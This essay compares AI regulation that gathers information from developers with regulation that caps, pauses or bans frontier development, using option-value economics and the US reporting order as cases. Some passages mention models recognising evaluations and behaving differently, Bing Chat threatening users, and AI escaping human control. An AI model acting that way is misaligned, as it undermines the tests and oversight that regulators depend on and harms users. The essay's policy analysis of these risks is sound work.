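# Information-Gathering Rules and Development Limits: Which Keep Future Options for Governing AI Open

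## The two kinds of rule and how they work

Governments have to regulate advanced artificial intelligence without knowing how dangerous it will become. The companies that build the most capable systems cannot reliably predict what the next one will be able to do, and they have commercial reasons to withhold much of what they know. A government can require developers to report what they are doing or limit what they may build. If it wants a later, better-informed government to still have real choices, which should it do first?

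An information-gathering rule makes developers tell a public body, or the public, something about their work without restricting what they build. A development limit restricts what they may train or build, through a cap, a pause or a ban. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for putting information first. They say governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the knowledge, staff and legal authority they would need to regulate well later. People who favour limits reply that developers cannot undo some of the steps they are about to take, so a government that only gathers information may end up well informed but unable to act.

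### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls this difficulty the evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Evidence about AI comes slowly because new abilities sometimes appear without warning and a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it once was.

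David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge's dilemma is that a society can steer a technology fairly easily while it is young, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

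In Collingridge's version of the evidence dilemma, waiting reduces a government's power over a technology as well as safety. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, attributes this loss of power to the interests that gather around a technology and then resist any change to it. Genus and Stirling show that Collingridge listed more causes: firms and countries compete along one favoured path and stop looking at others, experts grow dogmatic, and big projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure become very expensive to redirect. The last of these already applies to AI developers, who have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres.

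Parson does not think the dilemma is hopeless, because he finds that knowing a risk well can make up for a weak capacity to control it, and the reverse. Regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation could never calculate the odds of a rare catastrophe with much confidence, but they could build in many layers of precaution because they dealt with a limited number of facilities and competent operators. He concedes that a few decades with few deaths may be too short a record to settle whether this approach works. He placed AI among the hard cases because the term loosely covers many activities whose risks depend on how people use them. That seems right for AI as a whole, but training the very largest models is different because few companies can afford it, and lawmakers have tried to single out that activity.

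### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Most of the rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The definition includes models that only might have such abilities, and many of the duties they proposed begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. Developers need to know in advance whether the law covers them, so lawmakers looked for a criterion they could measure.

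They mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore occupy about 53,000 of those chips for a week. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a United States executive order required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until January 2025. Training cost is another possible measure, and a California bill that the governor vetoed set its threshold at $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

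Heim and Koessler prefer compute for practical reasons. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its performance. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and small firms fall below the threshold because large training runs are expensive. Estimates of risk or tests of ability would come closer to what a government cares about, but neither is easy to produce, especially before training starts.

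A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, however. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate developers would cross a threshold set at ten times today's largest run in about twenty months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler admit that it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down.

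Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that a model can gain a great deal from spending more computation on each answer, and suggests that a 10²⁴ FLOP model might then match one trained with 10²⁶. The European, American and British regimes that Ansari compared all count the compute used in training but not the compute used to produce answers.

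For these reasons Heim and Koessler want a threshold to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer review. They think it should generally not decide alone what safeguards a developer must adopt. If lawmakers set a reporting threshold at the wrong level, some firms file needless paperwork or officials overlook a model. A cap applies without further review, so the same mistake forbids harmless work or permits dangerous work.

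### What developers report, and to whom

Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 456*, summarises Winter and Bullock's distinction between transparency requirements, under which companies publish information, and reporting requirements, under which they give it to a government agency. Publication lets outsiders check a company's claims. Reports to an agency can be kept confidential, so they can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

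Registration, the simplest duty, requires a developer to enter its model in a government database before releasing it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the entry cover the company's identity, the model's size, its training compute and data, its security and any test results, and that the developer confirm or update it twice a year. The proposal includes no licence or safety standard. Officials would learn which models exist and which company to hold legally responsible for each. Other industries have long had similar duties. Suppliers of chemicals in the European Union, for example, must register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year. McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration with fines and by requiring other businesses to check that a model is registered before they use it. The second measure is in effect a small restriction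 within an information-gathering rule.

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority, usually within a deadline, when its system has caused harm or come close to it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes covering deaths, serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure and near misses, and sharing the reports with other developers and independent experts as well as government. American state laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". An authority that receives a report can investigate, warn others or revise its rules. How much it receives depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) says this may be partly due to doubt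 about what counts as a "serious incident" under European law.

Compute disclosure gives the earliest warning. A developer notifies an agency of a training run above the threshold while the run is planned or in progress, and the owners of very large computing clusters may owe a similar report. This lets officials prepare tests and find experts before the model exists. Kolt and colleagues would send details of training runs only to government, because the details are commercially sensitive. Officials have to take the reported figures largely on trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that developers have disclosed every run.

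Under evaluation sharing, a developer gives a public body the results of pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. The public body can then ask for further tests or propose safeguards. Of everything on this list, test results come closest to answering what a government wants to know. They are also subject to the problem Bengio and colleagues describe, in which a model recognises that it is being tested.

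The general case for information-gathering rules is that regulators who do not understand an industry regulate the wrong things. Kolt and colleagues cite early drafts of the European AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models at all. Anderljung and colleagues would add audits and legal protection for whistleblowers, since companies have reasons to leave things out of their reports. They also warn that a government holding secrets about frontier models becomes a target for theft, and should collect no more than it needs. Reports are of little use to an agency that cannot understand them or act on them, so Kolt and colleagues ask that the receiving agency have secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Without that authority, an agency that learns of a danger can only ask the company to deal with it.

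### Caps, pauses and bans

A cap forbids training above a stated size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. Those four prohibit training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread that suggests little agreement about where the danger lies. Three of them also set a lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. Two cap processing speed as well. At 10²⁰ operations per second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 116 days, and at 10¹⁹ it takes more than three years. This would leave an authority time to catch a violator before the run finished, then order a halt or impose penalties. The authority must know who is training what, so a working cap requires compute disclosure, with better verification than any government has now.

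A pause stops a class of work for a fixed period or until some condition holds. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours a compute threshold as the trigger, with test results guiding where it is set, and would let regulators revise the threshold quickly. During the pause, the government and outside experts assess the risk. Parson recounts that biologists paused experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. The terms for ending a pause need as much care as the trigger, because a pause with no stated end is hard to tell from a ban.

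A ban has no expected end. It may cover systems of a certain size or type, or an activity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human input. Officials need not judge each model on its merits, but they must detect violations and define well what is banned. Parson notes that researchers easily worked around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

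Licences let regulators decide case by case. Under the regime that Anderljung and colleagues discuss, a developer would need a regulator's approval before widely releasing a frontier model, and perhaps before training one. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

Many rules mix the two kinds. For example, a legislature can add a stop power to a reporting duty. A stop power is legal authority to block, withdraw or shut down a model that meets a stated condition. Developers can then build freely until a report or inspection shows that a model meets the condition. How much the rule restricts them depends on how the law words the condition and who decides whether a model meets it.

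### Four tests of a preserved option

Economists use the term option value for the value of being able to decide later, with better knowledge, instead of now. A government keeps an option only if it can use it in time, so the absence of a legal ban is not enough. For example, officials who could in principle halt a dangerous model do not have that option if they would hear of the model a month too late. Four tests, drawn mostly from Collingridge's and Parson's work, can show whether an option survives.

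1. Does the government know enough to choose? It needs some idea of what the risk is, what causes it, and what a remedy would cost. A stack of filings that no official can interpret does not pass.

2. Does it have legal power to act? Someone must hold the authority to refuse, halt or withdraw, and must have the staff to use it.

3. Can it act in time? The comparison is between how long the government takes to respond and how long it has before the step becomes irreversible. Nobody can recall a model after its weights, the numbers that make it up, have spread across the internet. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week, Anderljung and colleagues report, users had posted them on several websites. Preparation takes far longer. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible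 legal powers takes years.

4. Can a later government undo the rule itself? Collingridge used the term control cost for the expense of putting a mistaken decision right, and advised keeping it low. Winter and Bullock think regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, which for them counts against early restrictions. Parson would accept early controls under uncertainty, provided that regulators can tighten or loosen them as they learn.

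The fourth test is whether a rule can be undone, while the third covers whether the technology can be. A rule that a wiser government could easily repeal is also easy for its opponents to repeal. The American order that required reports on AI training above 10²⁶ FLOP lasted about fifteen months before a new president revoked it. The order passed the fourth test because it was easy to revoke, but its repeal deprived the government of a source of the knowledge required under the first test.

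## The argument over which kind keeps more options open

The theory of option value comes from economists who studied whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract that someone could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and the value people will place on the land in its natural state is uncertain but will be better known in a few years. A planner who compares the two choices using today's best estimates will develop too readily, because the comparison ignores the chance to decide again with better knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called this omitted value quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as the tax on development that would lead such a planner to the right decision. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the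 same result by studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a numerical example of the idea. A firm can build a widget factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever at no further cost, and a widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 now, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price went up. It would lose a year's sales, and half the time it would build nothing, yet this plan is worth $386 today, so the freedom to wait is worth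 $86.

Waiting is sometimes a mistake. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost year of sales would outweigh the protection against a bad price, and the firm should build immediately. A firm whose competitor is about to take the whole market may not be able to wait.

Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this kind of example into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is mathematically equivalent to the environmental one. In both, postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns during the wait and can still act afterwards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the conditions as uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. Irreversible actions can still be justified under the theory. Arrow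 and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which the planner should then weigh against its costs in the usual way.

People who argue about AI regulation mostly accept this reasoning but apply it to different decisions. Some think a restrictive law is the step that is hard to undo, and others think training or releasing a dangerous model is. They also disagree about whether governments would learn more by letting development continue or by stopping it.

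### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock assume that AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with serious military uses will end up under some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build. If so, they argue, governments should prepare now and accept a great deal of waste, since even a 5 per cent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. They call this strategy "radical optionality".

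Besides reporting requirements, supporters of information-gathering rules want independent auditors to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They also want federal protection for employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even where the company has broken no law. California's transparency law, SB 53, protects disclosures about catastrophic risk only if they come from employees whose job is to deal with such risks. Supporters want governments to hire more experts, perhaps with a reserve corps of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. They also want governments to help developers protect model weights from theft, because a government cannot control how people use a model once a foreign power has a copy.

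Winter and Bullock avoid restrictions partly because governments have been bad at predicting technology. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They also doubt that limits in democracies would lower the long-run risk of catastrophe, since research would continue in authoritarian states, and they point out that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Finally, they argue that even supporters of strict limits should back modest measures for now, because California and New York have passed transparency laws, while a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance soon.

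The plan is weakest when officials have to act, because a report does not give them the power to stop a release. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible legal authority, and they favor if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. But they deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, because governments could abuse them. They admit that the classic catastrophes, such as losing control of a superintelligent system or terrorists designing a biological weapon, call above all for quick executive action. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has said that measures that only preserve options are no longer enough.

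Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day stop being sufficient, and that a restrictive response could then be necessary and politically inevitable but might still come too late. Their best answer is the if-then rules, which put the power to restrict in place early and leave it unused until a set condition is met. But a legislature would have to pass these rules before the danger is plain, when legislators feel the least pressure to act.

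### Treating the absence of a law as the option

Rinehart (2025) applies the theory in the opposite direction in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He borrows the idea of a real option from corporate finance, where it means the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. He argues that regulators hold a similar option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, and that a new rule has to be good enough to make up for the flexibility they lose by adopting it. When technology develops faster than the law, he thinks governments should often leave the gap open and see where problems arise.

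He does not think waiting leaves AI unregulated. By his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on it, and agencies can also use consumer protection law, product recalls and the case law on algorithmic discrimination. He adds that companies want clear rules and prefer one federal law to lawsuits and a collection of state laws, because a single law reduces their legal risk. But he warns that rushing to give them legal certainty through badly written state laws could leave everyone worse off.

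The analogy is weak because the firm in Pindyck's example learns the new widget price for free after a year, while a regulator who waits mostly learns what the companies choose to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies about internal documents on design dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. A company that follows this advice will hold less evidence for a regulator to find.

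Casper and colleagues think industries have exploited the demand for evidence before. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies funded doubtful science and then said there was too little evidence to act. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone who asks for evidence about AI is doing the same. But a government that waits for proof gives companies a reason not to produce any, which makes the evidence dilemma worse.

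They respond by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to pass process rules straight away. They regard the needless paperwork that a badly set registration threshold would cause as practically negligible.

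Their list of 15 such goals includes registration, risk assessments by outside experts, records of computing power, and documents showing whether a developer has a procedure for shutting its systems down. They would also let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that careless companies would look bad beside careful ones. In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the list. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one goal, creating a government institute to study AI.

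Rinehart's partial reply is that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks (risks to humanity's survival). But a government cannot detect much if companies need not tell it anything, so this seems to be an argument for information-gathering rules. He objects most strongly to hurried state laws and would rather have the federal government deal with speculative risks. Winter and Bullock agree that frontier models are mainly a federal matter. But they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws because Congress passes so few bills (27 became law in 2023) that it would be unlikely to repeal the ban or replace the state laws with a federal rule. They think such a ban would close off options even though it would look like a decision to wait.

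Delay can also have drawbacks even if the decision-maker is learning. The forum post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* points out that putting off a good action often loses some of its benefit, and sometimes removes the chance to do anything like it. The question for regulators is therefore how long they will still be able to act, and supporters of a pause ask the same question about AI.

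### Stopping before the step that nobody can undo

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", under which a society pays a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while it gathers information. Supporters of a pause think this principle clearly applies to AI. A government cannot recall a model whose weights are public, and it may not be able to switch off a system that has escaped human control. Knowledge is also hard to reverse, and the economic model in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes that research is irreversible because people who have learned to make bombs will always know how.

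Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, extends the argument to models that look safe. He then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. If thieves took a model's weights and spread them, he argues, it would be hard to rule out that later improvements would make the model dangerous. A government could test the model thoroughly, find nothing alarming and still have lost the ability to control it. On this view, the decisive step may be training the model, which happens before a developer has any test results to report.

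He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a worldwide pause covering larger training runs, the best chips and the algorithms that make training more efficient. The pause would end once scientists could show how to go a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and then begin again. He thought this cycle might take decades.

He was much less sure about the pauses governments might actually adopt. If only some countries paused, researchers could move to the others. If a ban covered large training runs but not chips and algorithms, developers could advance quickly when it ended, and the public might decide that the ban's supporters had raised a false alarm. Weak enforcement could drive out the most careful developers and leave the less careful ones. He guessed that an American moratorium backed by statute and broad public support would probably be good, even with weak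 enforcement at first and no limits on chips. He guessed that a pause by executive order, which the next president would probably cancel, would be bad. He said he had little confidence in either guess.

This is in some tension with Winter and Bullock's worry that regulation is hard to remove, but both points may be right, because statutes tend to last and executive orders often do not. A government that wants a pause to preserve options therefore needs a measure that can survive an election but also end when the evidence changes. Neither a statute nor an executive order does both by default.

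### Whether waiting teaches anything

A pause may also prevent scientists from learning about systems that nobody has built. Fisher and Hanemann address the same problem with land. They distinguish independent learning, where knowledge arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, from dependent learning, where only development produces it. Biologists can find out whether a forest plant has medicinal uses without cutting the forest down, while an oil company drills exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth exploiting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. How much depends on how quickly the knowledge comes, and a few test wells may be enough.

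Economists have since built both assumptions into models of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time. They find that the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. In their model, companies adopt too quickly if they do not bear all the damage. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, attributes Acemoglu and Lensman's support for delay to their assumption that learning takes only time, as if researchers could settle the question in a laboratory. He assumes instead that harms show up only when people use the technology.

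In his model AI lasts for two periods. In each period it brings a benefit *b* and, if it is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner thinks it is harmful with probability μ and counts the second period at a fraction δ of the first. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely any harm is to appear, and if everyone adopts it the planner finds out for certain. If adoption is reversible, the planner then withdraws harmful AI and keeps safe AI, so full adoption at the start is worth

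*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

The last term is the second-period benefit, which the planner collects only if AI turns out to be safe. With illustrative values of 1 for the benefit, 5 for the damage and 0.9 for δ, adoption would be worthwhile for a planner who could learn nothing only if the probability of harm was below 20 per cent. With learning from use, it is worthwhile up to about 32 per cent, so even a rather pessimistic planner should go ahead to find out whether AI is safe.

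If adoption can't be reversed, it is justified only at lower probabilities of harm. With the same numbers, the planner should adopt AI fully only if the probability of harm is below about 12 per cent, partially if it is between there and about 23 per cent, and not at all above that. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution, as Arrow and Fisher found, but some use can still be worthwhile because of what people learn from it.

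Gans considers harms such as misinformation, job losses and cybersecurity threats, which a society can observe and then correct. His model fits catastrophes less well. The planner becomes more confident with each period without visible harm, which is dangerous if the first visible harm is a disaster. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

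Researchers can probably learn some things about AI without building larger models. Karnofsky thought that they could already learn a huge amount by studying the systems of 2023. But he also reported the opposing view that much safety research works better with more advanced systems. I see no way to settle this by theory, and the answer may differ from one risk to another.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning at once. A company decides how far to scale a technology in each period and cannot scale it back. Because it receives too large a share of the gains or bears too small a share of the harms, it moves faster than society would like. They prove that a regulator can do no better, in the worst case, than to set a speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it ran the technology itself, forbids the company to go faster,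 and revises the limit as it learns more. The company may go slower, for example because it has private information about a danger. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, this is also the only one in their model that a regulator would always want to keep to later, whatever had happened.

A speed limit is a form of pacing, which means slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling taught people a great deal and had not caused significant harm. They leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it. A regulator needs new information to adjust the limit as knowledge changes, so in practice a speed limit depends on reporting.

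### Using a pause to build something

Some supporters of strong regulation think that a pause alone achieves little. They expect that during a six-month halt companies would stockpile chips and improve their algorithms, and that someone would then build the dangerous system slightly later than planned. These supporters want governments to use the time to find out what developers are doing and gain the power to stop them. They propose a specialist agency, records of who owns the largest computing clusters, licences for the riskiest projects and an emergency power to order a halt. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if time makes a harmful technology safer, for instance because researchers find protections or legislators write better laws, so that waiting has a benefit besides learning.

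This list overlaps heavily with Winter and Bullock's, apart from the licences and the emergency power, and they would ask why anyone has to stop work while governments hire staff and write rules. The answer depends on whether dangerous models will arrive before governments can build the necessary institutions, which Winter and Bullock themselves say takes years. If so, only slower development would give governments enough time, but if not, governments can prepare without a pause. Neither side can show which is true. A government also might not use a pause well, since the halt itself removes some of the urgency.

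As a compromise, Karnofsky proposed agreeing in advance on the conditions that would justify a pause. He supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop if its models reach certain abilities before it has certain protections. People who disagree about today's danger might still agree on such conditions. He did not think company promises were enough, and expected that regulation would have to be stricter.

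### A worked example

A small calculation shows what each side's argument depends on. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose a new kind of AI is safe with probability 0.8 and dangerous with probability 0.2, and developing it is worth +10 to society if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. Going ahead without a rule is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average. Stopping forever is worth 0. If a government could learn at no cost whether the AI was safe, it would allow development only if it was, which would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

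Now suppose the government requires reports, at a cost of 0.5, while development continues. If the technology is dangerous, officials receive a warning and act on it in time with probability *a*. Otherwise the disaster happens. The value of reporting is

8 − 0.5 − 20(1 − *a*) = 7.5 − 20(1 − *a*).

Alternatively, the government pauses development. The delay cuts the expected gain from 8 to 5. With probability *l*, the pause reveals whether development is safe, and development resumes if it is. Otherwise development stays stopped, so the pause is worth 5*l*.

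| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No rule | −12 |
| Permanent stop | 0 |
| Reporting, warnings never heeded in time (*a* = 0) | −12.5 |
| Reporting, *a* = 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Reporting, warnings always heeded in time (*a* = 1) | 7.5 |
| Pause that teaches nothing (*l* = 0) | 0 |
| Pause with an even chance of learning the truth (*l* = 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Pause certain to reveal the truth (*l* = 1) | 5 |

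Reporting beats a pause when *a* is greater than 0.625 + 0.25*l*, where *l* is the chance that the pause reveals the truth. That threshold is 0.75 for a pause with an even chance of doing so and 0.875 for a fully informative one. Reporting beats a permanent stop when *a* is above 0.625.

Information is worth little without the power to act on it. If no official can stop a dangerous project, reporting is worth −12.5, slightly worse than having no rule, because companies have to do the paperwork and the disaster still happens. Even a good system can fail, since officials have to know of the danger, have the power to stop it and act in time. If each condition holds nine times in ten, *a* is about 0.73 and reporting is worth about 2.1, which is better than a permanent stop but worse than a pause with an even chance of learning the truth.

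A pause in development is worth little if nobody uses it to study the question, because it then amounts to a permanent stop. Gans similarly says that a government that chooses delay needs policies to ensure that learning takes place.

The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the probability of disaster were 0.05 instead of 0.2, going ahead with no rule would be worth +4.5, and a pause during which nobody learned anything would lose that value. Much of the disagreement between Rinehart and Karnofsky may be about this probability. The calculation also favors the pause because it assumes that everybody obeys it. If developers in another country carried on, the pausing country would give up some of the benefits and still face part of the danger.

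### Powers that get used

The calculation favours giving officials a stop power, because it raises *a*. Libertarians object that an agency with a power will find reasons to use it. Bullock (2026) compares the worry to handing the government a hammer and trusting it not to "start hallucinating nails", and says he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new authority. He and Winter rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They add that a well-informed government would need less heavy-handed measures than an ignorant one in an emergency. Bullock thinks companies might come to agree, because a sudden public demand for regulation would be worse for them if nobody in government knew how to regulate.

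The objection also applies to reporting rules, because information can lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues accept this, but argue that such restrictions would come about because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information. That is a good answer when officials act on the evidence, but it does not help a company whose government uses a safety power for some other purpose. Winter and Bullock think this has already happened in the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. They say the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

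The example can include part of this harm. Suppose that officials with a stop power also block a safe technology with probability *f*. Each such mistake loses the gain of 10, so the value of reporting falls by 8*f*. If officials never missed a danger but blocked safe systems a quarter of the time, reporting would still be worth 5.5, more than a fully informative pause. This figure leaves out political abuse, which may be the larger harm. Winter and Bullock's decision not to expand emergency powers probably lowers *f*, but it also lowers *a*. With these numbers, an increase in the probability of missing a danger reduces the value of reporting two and a half times as much as an equal increase in *f*.

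## Compute: a United States reporting order and an export cap

The United States has tried both kinds of rule on computing power through the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department branch that runs export controls. The bureau began collecting reports from AI developers in January 2024. A year later it issued a rule that capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. President Trump's administration cancelled both within four months of taking office. The two rules are more comparable than rules from different countries because they involved the same agency and some of the same lobbyists, although far more money depended on the cap.

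### The reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could also pose a serious security risk (Federal Register, 2023). Each company had to describe its current and planned training, say who held the model's weights, and explain how it protected both from attack. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the government published guidance on these tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software attacks, manipulation of people or events, and self-replication.

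The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines shared one data centre and fast network links and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Officials would therefore have known of every site that could train a reportable model that quickly, even if the developer reported nothing. A cluster a tenth as fast would need about four months for the same run, and its owner did not have to report it.

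Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, so he needed no new law from Congress. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes the act as a Cold War–era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. In a later proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau cited the passage it relied on, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and take sworn testimony, partly to study whether American industry can supply the military. The bureau therefore presented its safety questions as questions about supply. It reasoned that the armed forces would rely on products built with these models and needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also said it would use the answers to help decide whether the government should stimulate more development. The reporting duty did not allow officials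 to halt a training run, whatever a company reported.

On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law firm Akin, in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), reported that the Commerce Secretary had announced the government would use the act to learn about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies. Companies answered, but their answers do not appear to be public. The act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answers were candid or whether they changed any official's decision.

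### A quarterly rule that never took effect

One survey covers only a single point in time, so in September 2024 the bureau proposed quarterly reports. Each quarter, a company would e-mail the bureau a list of any training runs or clusters above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row and then stop. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year doing so.

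Business groups mostly argued about how often companies should report, not whether they should. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the trade association CCIA said it appreciated the bureau's efforts. It asked for reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, a safer channel than e-mail, and an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a general business lobby, asked for annual reports and the same confidentiality.

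Both groups divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and called the result, 333 hours each, too low. They may well be right, since engineers, testers, forecasters and lawyers would all have to contribute. But even ten times as many hours would take fewer than two full-time employees per company, a trivial cost for a firm that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

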